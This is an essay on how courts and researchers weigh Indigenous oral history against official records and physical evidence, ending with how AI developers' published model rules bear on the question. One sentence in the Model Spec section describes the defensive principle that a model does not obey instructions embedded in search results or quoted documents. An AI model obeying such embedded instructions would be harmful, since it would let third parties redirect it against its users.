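*Cowichan Tribes v Canada*, which the British Columbia Supreme Court decided on 7 August 2025, is the most detailed recent example. The Cowichan claimed title to Tl'uqtinus, a village site on the south arm of the Fraser River in what is now the city of Richmond, and the right to fish there. According to Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area*, the claim covered about 1,846 acres and the trial took 513 days. Justice Barbara Young's judgment runs to 863 pages.

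Young granted title to part of the area. This was the first time a Canadian court had declared Aboriginal title over land held in fee simple, the usual form of private ownership (OKT Law, *The Historic Cowichan Decision*, 2025).

The Cowichan faced another First Nation, the Musqueam, as well as a government. The Musqueam said that the south arm was their own territory. Eight people gave oral history evidence for the Cowichan and three for the Musqueam, so the judge had to weigh oral histories against each other as well as against documents.

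The central passage in *Bringing Order To Title*, the law firm Miller Titerle's analysis of the case (Caouette, 2025), is Young's statement of how oral history and documents relate as evidence. Uncontradicted oral history deserves as much weight as an uncontradicted document and generally needs no corroboration. If someone challenges the oral history, documents may help a judge to weigh it, and oral history may likewise help a judge to weigh a challenged document. Young called these general principles only.

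A calculation with invented figures shows how the approach works. Suppose a claim starts at 50% and an elder's account is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If nobody contradicts the elder, the probability rises to 80%. An independent document with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour would raise it to 92%, and one with a ratio of 3 against would lower it to 57%:

**odds = 1 × 4 × 3 = 12, or about 92%; odds = 1 × 4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.33, or about 57%**

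The document matters in both cases, but the elder's account is evidence even without it. A judge who required corroboration would have left the probability of the claim at 50% until the document was found.

#### The people the Spanish saw in 1792

In June 1792, Spanish explorers saw people around Porlier Pass, a channel between Valdes and Galiano islands off the coast of British Columbia. Their records did not establish who the people were. Two Cowichan witnesses, Luschiim and the elder Florence James (Thiyuas), gave oral history about Cowichan villages on both islands. Young inferred from both sources that the people the explorers saw were Cowichan.

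The Spanish record gave a date and showed that outsiders had seen people there, and the oral history identified those people as Cowichan. The record did not independently confirm their identity, so that part of the finding rests on the oral history. A judge who used oral history only to confirm documents would have had no identification to confirm.

*The Cowichan Decision Explained* (Hickling, 2026), a defence of the ruling, notes that oral history, archaeology and the earliest reports by explorers, traders and officials all pointed to a permanent Cowichan settlement. The settlement had 108 longhouses. Under cross-examination, the Crown's expert admitted a mistake about the settlement.

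The official records, however, disagreed. Richard Moody, the colony's chief commissioner of lands, was responsible for an 1859 survey whose map marked the Cowichan settlement. The governor had told him to reserve such sites. Instead, Young found, Moody secretly bought land there through an agent, and other well-placed men followed. Someone who read only the later titles would find a chain of registered owners and no village, although the survey map showed one there.

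#### Garry Point

Garry Point, at the mouth of the south arm, lay outside the claim area, but the Musqueam relied on it to show that they had lived on the south arm at the same time as the Cowichan. According to their oral history, the Point family lived there and went to the main Musqueam village on the north arm in winter. The Cowichan replied that this account described a time after colonisation.

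Young turned to a survey, an account by government official Frank Devlin, and Dominic Point's testimony from an earlier lawsuit. She concluded that people of mixed Sumas, Cowichan and Musqueam descent had used the place as a campground, and that nobody built permanent homes there until the late 1800s.

Here documents largely decided between the two oral histories, although Point's evidence was itself a spoken account that a court had recorded. This method suited the question because both sides could accept that the family had lived at Garry Point, but they disagreed about when. A dated survey is good evidence of timing, whereas a family story may be accurate in every other detail and still not establish the decade.

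#### Who needed permission to fish

The documents were less useful in the dispute over fishing. According to the law firm Mandell Pinder, the Musqueam's oral history was that the Cowichan could use the south arm only through marriage and kinship with the Musqueam and related peoples, and that visiting relatives checked in on arrival and reaffirmed these ties. Young rejected this account for several reasons, including expert evidence that no single nation could have controlled such large salmon runs, and a record that showed the Musqueam and related peoples had only campsites on the south arm, not permanent villages.

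Neither reason fully answers the Musqueam argument. People can follow a rule about asking permission even if nobody could stop them from breaking it. The two nations broadly agreed that Coast Salish law, which both followed, gave access to resources through kinship, but they disagreed about whether it applied on this stretch of river. Fur traders could easily see longhouses and campsites, but they might well have missed a greeting between cousins that renewed a fishing right. If a judge settles conflicts between oral histories by consulting outsiders' records, the side whose claim rests on visible things has an advantage.

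#### The Musqueam's criticism and the appeal

The day after the ruling, the Musqueam said in a news release that the court had given their oral history little weight and had given priority to settlers' journals and maps as interpreted by non-Indigenous experts. Caouette largely agrees about the method. He argues that where the two oral histories conflicted, Young checked them against other sources and so used them as confirmatory evidence, which the Supreme Court had warned against in *Delgamuukw*.

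The criticism is partly fair on fishing permission but less so on Garry Point. Giving two conflicting accounts equal weight doesn't show which one is right, so a judge needs other evidence. McEachern, by contrast, gave oral history no weight even when nobody had a better account. Young also examined the documents critically. The Musqueam argued that Hudson's Bay Company traders had used the name "Cowichan" too broadly in their journals of 1827 to 1830. She accepted that one entry from February 1829 supported them, but found that the traders had distinguished carefully between peoples in other entries.

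British Columbia appealed in 2025, and the case may eventually reach the Supreme Court of Canada, according to an article on Mondaq. Young's statement about uncontradicted oral history draws on earlier authority, but Young is a trial judge, so higher courts could revise it.

### Nuchatlaht: a title claim without oral history

The Nuchatlaht, a First Nation on the west coast of Vancouver Island, relied on historical documents, ethnography and archaeology to claim title to part of Nootka Island. In April 2026 the British Columbia Court of Appeal recognised their title to the whole area they claimed.

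| | Cowichan | Nuchatlaht |
|---|---|---|
| Trial days | 513 | 54, plus 3 in a second phase |
| Area claimed | About 7.5 km² | About 201 or 210 km², depending on the source |
| Oral history | Eight Cowichan and three Musqueam witnesses | None or very little |
| Rival First Nation in the claim area | Yes | No |
| Privately owned land in the claim area | Yes | No |

JFK Law's *BC Court of Appeal Confirms Aboriginal Title to Entire Claim Area* reports that the Nuchatlaht presented no oral history evidence, while the law firm Gowling WLG describes their oral history evidence as minimal. Presenting little or none probably shortened the trial, as did the choice of land. The Nuchatlaht drew their claim to avoid private property and areas that other First Nations also claimed, but a claim to Tl'uqtinus could not have avoided either.

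The dispute centred on gaps in the physical evidence. Indigenous people on this coast strip bark or cut planks from living trees, and archaeologists can sometimes date the scars this leaves. The trial judge gave little weight to scars made after 1846 and found "almost no evidence" that the Nuchatlaht had used the interior. He recognised title only to a coastal strip of about 11 square kilometres, below 100 metres in elevation.

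The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had misread the evidence. Loggers had removed many trees, surveyors had searched only some areas, and old scars on trees are hard to find and date. Scars from shortly after 1846 can also suggest what people were doing shortly before. The judge had required proof of use for each part of the territory, when the proper question was whether the Nuchatlaht had used and controlled the territory as a whole.

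A lack of datable trees raises the same problem as a missing record. Suppose that if people used a valley, there is only a 10% chance that a datable tree from before 1846 has survived and that a surveyor has found it. If an unused valley would never contain such a tree, finding none lowers the probability of use from 50% to only about 47%.

The case also shows that documents don't always favour the state. The provincial government opposed the claim, and the Nuchatlaht won with a largely documentary record. But the phrase "without oral history" slightly understates the role of spoken knowledge, because ethnographers usually learn about a people's boundaries and harvests by asking them. The Nuchatlaht benefited because earlier researchers had written this knowledge down. A people no ethnographer had visited would find it much harder to use the same strategy.

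### A treaty text and the people who heard it read

In *Re Paulette* (1973), Chief François Paulette and other Dene chiefs tried to file a caveat, a formal notice of a claim, over about a million square kilometres of Canada's Northwest Territories. The federal government relied on Treaties 8 and 11, whose written terms say that the Indigenous signatories surrendered the land, but elders contradicted those terms.

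Justice William Morrow travelled to Dene communities to hear witnesses. Some of the elders had been present when a commissioner negotiated Treaty 11 in 1921, so their evidence was largely eyewitness testimony rather than oral tradition. They remembered an agreement about peace and friendship, with no mention of giving up their land. Morrow found enough doubt about whether the land had been surrendered for the chiefs to pursue their claim.

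The treaty was authentic, and the elders did not need to show otherwise. It was good evidence of what officials had drafted in English but much weaker evidence of what an interpreter had told people who couldn't read it. Officials had an interest in recording a surrender and the elders in denying one, but the elders could describe the conversation, which was not recorded in the text.

Higher courts later overturned Morrow's decision on another ground, that the law did not allow a caveat on unregistered Crown land with no certificate of title. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld that result against the chiefs in 1976 without ruling on the elders' evidence.

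### A settler's memoir in Australia

The Yorta Yorta, who claimed land and waters along the Murray and Goulburn rivers, fared much worse in the Australian courts. The law required them to show that they had observed their traditional laws and customs, substantially without interruption, since the British took sovereignty.

The trial judge, Howard Olney, had oral testimony from many Yorta Yorta witnesses and the writings of Edward Curr, who had run sheep on the land in the 1840s. Olney treated Curr as the most credible source on traditional life and gave the oral testimony less weight. For example, witnesses said by tradition they took only the food they needed from the land. Curr had observed no such practice, so Olney concluded it was not a traditional custom.

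Curr's main book on the subject, *Recollections of Squatting in Victoria*, came out in 1883, about forty years after the events. It was based on the memory of one man, who had occupied the land in question. Curr had been there at the time, which no living witness had. But an outsider could easily have watched people fish without learning the rules they followed, so his failure to notice a custom is weak evidence that there wasn't one.

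Besides Curr, Olney relied on an 1881 petition in which Aboriginal people from the area asked for land and said that settlers and the government had taken theirs. In 2002 the High Court of Australia dismissed the Yorta Yorta's appeal by five votes to two. It is hard to say whether the Yorta Yorta would have won if the oral evidence had been given more weight, because under the legal test even a judge who believed every witness might have found that settlement had interrupted the customs.

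### Testing rival traditions by recent facts

When two communities tell different histories of the same land, a judge may have no old documents to consult. The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Ghana, dealt with this problem in *Kojo II v Bonsie* (1957). Lord Denning observed that when traditional histories conflict, one side must be mistaken, but both may honestly believe what they say. How confidently the witnesses speak is therefore little help. It is better to establish what has happened on the land in recent years and ask which history fits those facts more closely.

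Suppose two villages each say that their ancestors founded a farm, and one of them has collected rent from the farm's tenants for thirty years without protest. If the chance of this happening is 80% when that village's history is true and 20% when the other's is true, the rent raises the probability of that village's history from 50% to 80%. Living people can attest to the rent, so the method requires no archive.

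Testing oral history against recent facts fails when force or government policy explains those facts. If soldiers drove one village out forty years ago, its rival would be collecting rent on the land whichever history was true, so the rent would not be evidence for either. At Tl'uqtinus, Justice Young could have learned almost nothing from recent use about who occupied the land in 1846, because officials had sold the village site to themselves and their associates, so she needed evidence from before the sales.

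### The working rules

Courts in different countries apply different laws, and *Yorta Yorta* in particular doesn't fit the Canadian approach. The more useful rules from these cases are:

| Question | Rule | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Should the judge hear the account at all? | Yes, if it is useful and the witness is a reasonably reliable source, unless it would do more harm than good | *Mitchell* |
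| Can it prove a fact without a document? | Yes, it can have independent weight | *Delgamuukw* |
| Does it need corroboration? | Generally only if someone challenges it | *Cowichan* |
| How far does it go? | Only as far as what the witness said and was in a position to know | *Mitchell*, *Drew* |
| What if it contradicts a document? | Test each against the other, and ask what the document is really evidence of | *Cowichan*, *Re Paulette* |
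| What if two traditions conflict? | Look for evidence that doesn't depend on either, such as recent use or older records, and check what could have distorted it | *Kojo II v Bonsie*, *Cowichan* |

The corroboration rule depends most on the setting. In the Cowichan trial, governments and a rival First Nation had lawyers, experts and 513 days to contradict a witness. If nobody did, that was some evidence that the account was sound. When no opponent has tested an account, the lack of a challenge may mean only that nobody who knew better has heard it. The same is true of an unchallenged entry in a land register.

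## Oral traditions checked against physical evidence

A judge who accepts or rejects an elder's account seldom finds out whether it was true. Physical evidence such as a shipwreck, a dead forest or the depth of the sea floor can sometimes help to show whether it was. These cases matter for language models because a model that discounts oral accounts is biased only if it gives them less weight than their reliability warrants.

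### Inuit accounts of the Franklin expedition

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two British naval ships, HMS Erebus and HMS Terror, into the Arctic to look for a sea route to the Pacific, and he and his crews never came back. In 1854 John Rae, who was surveying the coast for the Hudson's Bay Company, met Inuit who told him that a party of white men had starved to death some years earlier. He bought some of the expedition's belongings from them. The Inuit said the starving men had eaten their dead, and Rae wrote in a letter to the company, *Rae's Dreadful Findings Described* (1854), that survivors had met a fate "as melancholy and dreadful as it is possible to imagine".

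Charles Dickens attacked this claim three months later in *The Lost Arctic Voyagers*. He accepted Rae's relics as proof that the men were dead, but not the Inuit account of cannibalism. He wrote that "the word of a savage is not to be taken for it", in a passage reproduced by Mystic Seaport, a maritime museum. This is a plain case of what Fricker calls testimonial injustice. A better reason for caution was that Rae's informants had not seen the bodies and were repeating what other Inuit had told them.

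Rae replied in *Dr. Rae's Report on Franklin in Charles Dickens' "Household Words"* that Inuit would lie if they had something to gain, but that a little cross-questioning exposed the lie. His view of the Inuit was condescending too, but he tested what they said instead of dismissing it because of who they were. According to *The last resource* (2018), Anne Keenleyside's forensic work found cut marks on the men's bones, which was clear evidence that the Inuit had told the truth.

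Inuit accounts also helped searchers find one of the ships. In the 1860s a man named Inukpujijuk told the American explorer Charles Francis Hall where it had sunk. According to the Vasa Museum's *Back to Terror & Erebus*, the accounts repeatedly mentioned Grant Point and O'Reilly Island, about 25 km apart. In 2014 searchers found Erebus almost halfway between them.

Parks Canada (2024) fairly credits Inuit oral history with helping to guide the search for Franklin's ships, but luck also played a part. The team had spent six years searching with sonar, according to Parks Canada's *Inuit traditional knowledge*. In 2014 it decided to try further north, near the ships' last known location. Nunatsiaq News' *After 165 years, Inuit knowledge leads to Franklin's wrecks* reports that the team returned to the area the Inuit had described only because of poor ice conditions. Members of a Nunavut government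 team then found two objects from one of the wrecks on an island, and Parks Canada moved its search nearby.

The ships' last known location came from a note the crew left in 1848. The note was good evidence of where they abandoned the ships, but a poor guide to where Erebus sank, because the ship moved afterwards.

Neither wreck is a pure test of oral tradition. Hall wrote down what Inukpujijuk told him, so some of the evidence survived on paper. Other accounts passed from one generation to the next, and Louie Kamookak of Gjoa Haven spent more than 30 years recording them. Royal Museums Greenwich's *How Inuit oral history helped locate Erebus* explains that searchers found Terror in 2016 after another resident, Sammy Kogvik, described wood he had seen sticking up through the sea ice six years earlier. His report was eyewitness testimony rather than oral tradition.

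### The 1700 Cascadia earthquake

The Cascadia fault lies about 80 km off the Pacific coast of North America and runs from the middle of Vancouver Island to northern California. It produced an earthquake of about magnitude 9 on the evening of 26 January 1700. Scientists had recognised the fault by the mid-1960s, but at first they assumed that it couldn't produce great earthquakes, because it was quiet and no large earthquake had occurred on it since Europeans settled the coast.

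Japanese records supplied the date. They describe a tsunami that arrived without an earthquake, and Scientific American's *Thunderbird and the Orphan Tsunami* notes that the headman at Miho never learned what caused it. In North America, geologists found dead cedars whose roots had suddenly dropped into salt water, and tree rings confirmed the year.

Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues (2005), in *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake*, looked for the same event in 40 Indigenous stories from 32 sources. Nine stories contained enough information to estimate a date. Chief Louis Nookmis of the Huu-ay-aht First Nation told one of them in 1964. The land shook at night, he said, and a wave destroyed the people of Pachena Bay but did not reach a village on high ground. The story came from his grandfather's father, who was born around 1800, and concerned events four generations before that man's time. If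 a generation is 15 to 40 years, the range is:

**earliest = 1800 − (4 × 40) = 1640; latest = 1800 − (4 × 15) = 1740**

Some of the nine ranges start as early as 1400 or end as late as 1825, but every one includes the years from 1690 to 1715. The midpoints average 1690, or 1701 without the earliest and latest. Judging by how widely the midpoints vary, the average could easily be wrong by 20 years in either direction, so the method is not precise enough to give weight to how close the second figure is to 1700.

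The researchers also knew the earthquake's date before they began. They chose 40 stories that were clear and described typical effects of great earthquakes, fewer than a third of the known stories about shaking or flooding. Four of the nine datable stories mention only flooding, which an earthquake in South America could have caused. Some undated stories are probably about earlier Cascadia earthquakes, according to Hakai Magazine's *The Great Quake and the Great Drowning*.

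Even so, the agreement is hard to dismiss, because the peoples of this coast spoke more than a dozen languages and their stories describe the right kinds of damage in the right places at about the right time. The official US page on the earthquake, USGS's *M 9.0*, now lists the study of these stories among its references.

The lack of any settler record of a great earthquake was much weaker evidence. As Ludwin and colleagues note, geologists have found signs of at least seven great earthquakes in 3,500 years, or about one every 500 years. If they happen at random, the chance of having none in about 150 years of settlement is:

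**e^(−150/500) ≈ 74%**

A fault that couldn't produce great earthquakes would have a 100% chance of staying quiet, so the quiet period has a likelihood ratio of 0.74. A scientist who began with a 50% probability that the fault was dangerous should have lowered it only to about 43%.

### Aboriginal stories of a rising sea

Nunn and Reid (2015), in *Aboriginal Memories of Inundation of the Australian Coast*, present stories from 21 places around Australia and argue that most are memories of the sea rising after the last ice age, more than 7,000 years ago. By their account, most researchers think oral memories of particular events last no more than 500 to 800 years.

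In one story, an ancestral figure named Ngurunduri pursues his two runaway wives along the south coast. He sees them crossing to Kangaroo Island on foot and makes the sea rise to drown them. Nunn and Reid used sea-floor charts to work out how much lower the sea must have been for anyone to walk across. They then looked up when the sea around Australia was last that low.

| Place | What the story describes | How much lower the sea must have been | Estimated age |
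|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo Island | Women crossing from the mainland on foot | 32–35 m | 10,080–10,950 years |
| Spencer Gulf | A valley with lagoons and marshes | 22–50 m | 9,330–12,460 years |
| Port Phillip Bay | A hunting ground for kangaroos | 8–12 m | 7,820–9,300 years |
| Moreton and North Stradbroke Islands | A single island that the wind broke in two | 2–8 m | Recent |

The method dates the landscape a story describes, which may be much older than the story itself. The sea around Australia has not been much lower than it is now for 7,000 years. Unless sand and mud explain the change, any story in which today's sea floor was dry land will therefore get an age of at least 7,000 years, even if somebody invented it in 1800. For stories about Port Phillip Bay, the error could be thousands of years. The bay may have dried out between 2,800 and 1,000 years ago, when sediment blocked its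 entrance, and Nunn and Reid accept that most of the stories may refer to that period.

Nunn and Reid's main reason for thinking the stories are memories is that people all around the coast describe the sea coming in and staying, while no known Aboriginal story describes it falling. But people who look across shallow water at an island might well guess that it was once part of the mainland. Nunn and Reid acknowledge a similar problem with meteorites. Some Aboriginal stories describe the formation of craters that are hundreds of thousands of years old, from before anyone lived in Australia. They think people are less likely to have guessed that the sea rose, but concede that the age of the traditions "can never be proven".

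A story about drowned land is better evidence if it includes a detail nobody could guess from the shore. One version of the Spencer Gulf story mentions a line of freshwater lagoons. The Indindji people of Queensland name a drowned place, Mudaga, after the pencil pines said to have grown there. Cores from the sea floor could show whether the lagoons and pines existed.

The length of time is also a problem. At 25 years per generation, 7,000 years is 280 generations. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on a detail correctly, and nobody corrected mistakes, the chance that the detail would survive is:

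**0.99²⁸⁰ ≈ 6%**

With a 99.9% chance per generation, it rises to 76%. Over the eight generations in 200 years, even the lower rate gives 92%. Stories as old as Nunn and Reid suggest would therefore need very good checking. They describe a system in which a man teaches his children the stories of his country and his sister's children judge whether his son has learned them properly, but they point out that a practice that exists today isn't necessarily thousands of years old.

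### The sceptics

In 1915 the American anthropologist Robert Lowie wrote that he could attach no historical value to oral traditions "under any conditions whatsoever". The essay collection *Folklore* calls this the strongest such statement in North America. Lowie was answering two colleagues, John Swanton and Roland Dixon, who had used tribal traditions as evidence of past migrations. He argued that we can know a tradition is true only from other evidence, which then makes the tradition unnecessary. He repeated his objections in 1916 as the retiring president of the American Folklore Society.

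Lowie's argument overlooks that a tradition can lead people to the other evidence, as Inuit accounts did with Erebus. A source that is right on points people can check also deserves more trust on points they can't. But his objection is persuasive where a match depends on interpretation. In stories from Vancouver Island to northern Oregon, a giant bird called Thunderbird fights Whale, and in some he lifts Whale into the air and drops him on land. Ludwin and colleagues read this as an image of shaking and flooding. None of these stories has a date, and a reader who had never heard of the earthquake could think they describe a storm.

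Lowie's position still has supporters. The archaeologist Ronald Mason finds oral traditions highly dubious as history, according to The Archaeological Conservancy's review of his book *Inconstant Companions*.

Henige (2009), in *Impossible to Disprove Yet Impossible to Believe*, raises another problem, that an oral tradition may agree with a document because somebody read the document and retold it. Henry Tate, who supplied the anthropologist Franz Boas with Tsimshian stories from British Columbia, turned some written traditions back into oral ones. Witnesses in the *Delgamuukw* case could consult the published proceedings of a royal commission that had heard similar evidence between 1913 and 1916. This access makes agreement with the older testimony weaker confirmation than it looks, though it doesn't prove that the witnesses copied it.

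Australian flood stories could have borrowed from the Bible in the same way, since missionaries who translated it into local languages usually began with Genesis. In a Queensland story that the missionary Ernest Gribble published in 1932, the gods raise the sea to drown a man named Gunya for eating a forbidden fish, and he escapes to the hills. The story clearly resembles Noah's, but the sea never goes back. Nunn and Reid use this difference to argue that the Australian stories did not come from the Bible. This is a good argument against wholesale borrowing, though a storyteller could have added the divine punishment to an older account.

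Very old traditions are also difficult to refute. The Klamath people of Oregon tell how the spirit Skell pulled a volcano down on his enemy Llao and created Crater Lake. *The tyranny of literacy* treats the story as a memory of an eruption 7,700 years ago. Henige replies that the story may have gone unwritten for fifty or sixty years after Europeans arrived, and that several collections of Klamath myths omit it. Neither point shows that the story is recent. But anyone who saw a lake inside a broken mountain could guess that the mountain had collapsed, so the story's match with geology is weak evidence of a memory.

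Henige also doubts claims that strict rules kept traditions accurate. Scholars used to describe societies that punished a reciter's mistakes with death or exile, but he asks how anyone would have detected a mistake. Rulers could equally have punished people for failing to adopt a new version. He compares traditions to a wiki in which each edit replaces the last and the old text is almost impossible to recover. Wikipedia does keep its old versions, unlike a purely oral tradition.

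The kingdom of Gonja in northern Ghana is a rare case in which an oral tradition was written down both before and after it changed. *The Consequences of Literacy* (Goody and Watt, 1963) reports that around 1900 people said the founder, Ndewura Jakpa, had seven sons, each of whom had ruled one of the seven divisions whose chiefs could become king. Two of the divisions then disappeared, one because its rulers had supported an invader and the other because the British changed boundaries. Sixty years later, people said that Jakpa had five sons.

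The story could have changed without anyone lying. People used the sons to explain who could be king, and they had little reason to remember two sons who no longer served that purpose. Everyone who might have corrected the story could have forgotten them too. The earlier version isn't necessarily true either, since seven sons may have suited a kingdom with seven eligible divisions.

### Vansina's tests

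The historian Jan Vansina thought historians could allow for such changes. In *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), he treated an oral tradition as a text that needs the same criticism as a written one. Four of his tests are especially useful here.

A historian should ask who told whom, and how the first person knew. In 1913 Annie Miner Petersen, aged 73, said that her grandfather had seen an old woman who, as a girl, survived a great flood by getting caught in a tree. Her grandfather is the only person named between the survivor and Petersen. A historian can't trace a story this way if its only stated source is that "people have always told" it.

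If ten villages learned a story from the same travelling singer, their versions count as one account. Versions from groups with little contact with each other are stronger evidence, particularly if they agree on details that serve no purpose in the story.

The number of Jakpa's sons determined who could rule Gonja, so people had a motive to change it. The Inuit who spoke to Rae had no obvious reason to invent a story of cannibalism, since they could sell him relics without one.

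Communities often have detailed accounts of recent generations and of their origins, but very little about the time between, which is called the floating gap. The gap moves forward as generations pass, and people forget ancestors who were once recent. A founder who seems to have lived ten generations ago may have lived much earlier, so counting generations is a poor way to date old events. One of the nine Cascadia dates rests on a statement that a masked dance began "about 12 generations ago", and its range covers 300 years.

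Some critics wanted to exclude oral traditions altogether. Vansina's *For Oral Tradition (But Not Against Braudel)* answers a historian who dismissed them because they lack absolute dates and are selective. Traditions often do lack absolute dates, but this matters only when the question is about dates, and archives are selective too.

### Reliable traditions and reliable records

Confirmed traditions are easier to find than failed ones because people write about them more often. As a hypothetical example, imagine 1,000 traditions that can be checked against physical evidence, of which 300 are right. If writers publicise 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures, readers will hear about 270 successes and 35 failures, and will think that traditions are right about 89% of the time rather than 30%. The Franklin and Cascadia cases are famous because the accounts proved right. To measure how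 often traditions are accurate, researchers would have to list them before looking for the physical evidence, and then publish every result.

Until someone does that, these cases only suggest what to look for. The best-supported accounts concern fairly recent events, at most a few centuries old. They name specific places, which leaves less room for interpretation, and several independent lines of evidence support them. Rules for correct telling probably help too, but the evidence for this is weaker. A good test would compare traditions about events of the same age in societies with and without such rules.

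An official record can fail for the same reasons as a tradition:

| Question | Written record that does badly |
|---|---|
| How did the writer know? | Genealogies that British officials in Nigeria took from what people told them |
| Do several records come from separate observers? | Ontario land surrenders that may have repeated the first official decision |
| Did the people behind it stand to gain? | Land titles at Tl'uqtinus, where the commissioner of lands secretly bought land |
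| Does it cover the right period? | Settlers' earthquake records, which covered about 150 years of a 500-year cycle |

The Tiv discussed their genealogies in court when they disagreed about one another's rights and duties. Early British administrators wrote the genealogies down so that later officials could use them in judgments. According to Goody and Watt, officials were still using these lists forty years later, when the Tiv said they were wrong. The officials regarded the lists as fact and couldn't accept that people without writing knew the past better than earlier officials had. Neither side realised that the Tiv had always adjusted their genealogies as groups grew, split and moved. The lists were good evidence of what the Tiv had said forty years earlier, but they had never reliably shown who the ancestors were, and they no longer reflected people's current rights and duties.

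## Rules for how a model should weigh unwritten testimony

A Canadian judge who hears an elder's account can consult Supreme Court rulings on such evidence, but a language model has only its training and its instructions. Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and parts of these affect how much weight a model should give an official record. The examples in them concern nurses, tarot cards and tobacco companies rather than land.

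### Official bodies in Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 21 January 2026) describes the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. The passage closest to the question of records is about calibration, which means being as confident as the evidence warrants. Askell and colleagues want Claude to stay calibrated even where this puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and to disagree with experts when it has good reason.

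Claude may depart from an official account only if it has evidence against it, and it should doubt a village's story on the same terms, so this permission doesn't favour villages. Where a statute makes the registered person the owner, the register settles who the legal owner is, and the permission matters little.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues treat documents and search results as information for Claude to evaluate. Claude might trust a well-established programming tool, they write, but should be sceptical of "low-quality or unreliable websites". A low-quality website can still be reliable. A herders' association, for example, may have a badly built site and still be the best source on its own grazing rules. Anthropic may also give Claude more specific guidance on weighing search results, and may use some guidelines in training without publishing them widely, so an outsider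 can't tell from the constitution alone whether Claude has learned to rank government sites first.

On political and social topics, Claude should by default try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and prefer neutral terms to loaded ones. But Askell and colleagues also condemn "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy. Claude therefore has to decide whether a land dispute is unsettled or merely has two sides, and the passage doesn't specify whose agreement counts as consensus.

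None of these passages mentions oral tradition or customary law, and the nearest example is about tarot. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context makes clear that the answer is about the practice. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain who may sell land under a village's custom without taking a position on state law. This wouldn't work for "Who owns this field?", because the user might be asking about either custom or state law.

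### Authority and objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives instructions five levels of authority, from "root" rules that nobody can override down to guidelines that context can change (OpenAI, 2025). Search results and quoted documents have no authority by default, so a model shouldn't obey instructions it finds in either a land registry's web page or an elder's transcribed interview. The levels have no bearing on whether the model should believe these sources, although they are easy to mistake for a ranking of sources.

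The rules that concern belief are defaults. The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the defaults of February 2025, which include assuming an objective point of view and presenting perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can override truthfulness and objectivity only with an explicit instruction, so that a model's factual stance doesn't change without anyone noticing. A model that follows these defaults shouldn't start agreeing with a village's account merely because the user seems to come from that village.

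People disagree about what an objective person would do with an unwritten account, so appealing to objectivity doesn't settle how a model should treat one. The same difficulty arises with an update on 18 August 2026 that, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, clarifies how a model should handle "false or unsupported premises". The release note doesn't define "unsupported". Suppose a villager asks how a company got the village's land when the village never sold it. No document supports that premise, but the elders' account does. A model that counts only documents as support will correct the villager.

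The overview and ranking of instructions in the Spec's October 2025 text don't mention oral or customary knowledge either. OpenAI does say that changes it makes to adapt ChatGPT and its other consumer products to a particular country should not override any principle above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. Objectivity is above that level, so OpenAI shouldn't quietly give one country's users their government's version of a land dispute. But a government could use the legal exception by passing a law that requires its version.

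### An invented dispute over a 1923 sale

Neither company's rules cover conflicts between an official register and villagers' testimony. Four simple rules could cover them, and an invented case shows how the four differ.

According to a 1923 entry in a district land register, a village headman sold 40 hectares of pasture to a trading company and confirmed the sale with his thumbprint. Villagers say they never sold the land. Their elders say the headman let the company graze its horses there for ten years in return for cloth and salt, and that the company then refused to leave. A family that later bought the land from the company farms it today. Under the country's law, the registered owner is the legal owner unless a court corrects the entry.

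A user asks a model whether the village sold the land in 1923.

### Trust official records by default

A model that follows this rule answers yes. The best argument for the rule is that other people can check the answer. Anyone with access to the archive can read the same entry, and its wording has stayed the same since 1923, whereas a tradition can change to suit later circumstances, as the story of Jakpa's sons did in Gonja. Models also tend to give repeated claims more weight, and a register is much harder than the web to flood with copies of a false claim. Askell and colleagues argue more generally that clear rules are predictable and make a model harder to manipulate.

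The main objection is that an entry also stays the same if it was wrong from the start. The company had a motive to register a ten-year lease as a sale, and the headman may not have been able to read what he was confirming. A model that trusts the entry repeats the company's version to everyone who asks.

Supporters of trusting official records by default could reply that contrary evidence can override the default. But if only another document counts as contrary evidence, a village without documents can never successfully challenge a record. If the elders' account counts too, the model is already weighing how reliable each source is.

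Training a model on this rule could also affect its behaviour in other areas. Askell and colleagues worry that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might learn to put avoiding blame ahead of helping the user. A model taught always to cite the register might learn the same priority, like the farming chatbot that relied on official advice because it was easier to defend.

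### Present both accounts without ranking them

Here the model reports the entry and the elders' account and leaves the judgement to the user. The user then hears the village's side, which would never appear in a register. This approach also limits the damage from a model's errors, which Askell and colleagues point out can repeat across many conversations. A model that wrongly sided with the company would mislead everyone who asked about the pasture.

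The objection is that the rule treats strong and weak evidence alike. Even if the company's own letters described a ten-year lease, the model would still present the sale as an equal possibility. It would also present a recently invented tradition as an equal possibility.

A model's wording can also implicitly favour one account. "Records show that the village sold the land, but villagers claim otherwise" includes both sides but clearly favours the records. "The register records a sale, and the village's elders describe a ten-year lease" is much more neutral.

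### Weigh each source by its reliability on the question

Suppose that a sale is as likely as not before anyone looks at the evidence, and that the chance of an entry like this is 90% if the village did sell. If it didn't, there is an 80% chance that its elders would deny a sale today. If it did, the chance is 40%, because people may forget a sale or have reasons to deny it. The elders' denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, for a sale. If the two sources are independent, Bayes' rule gives:

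**odds of a sale = 1 × (0.90 / chance of such an entry without a sale) × 0.5**

The result depends on how the district kept its register:

| Practice in the district | Chance of such an entry without a sale | Likelihood ratio of the entry | Probability that the village sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrars questioned sellers in their own language | 2% | 45 | 96% |
| Registrars accepted thumbprints without questions | 30% | 3 | 60% |
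| Companies routinely registered leases as sales | 60% | 1.5 | 43% |

The strongest argument for this rule is that the same entry and the same denial should lead to different answers in different districts, and only this one of the four rules produces them.

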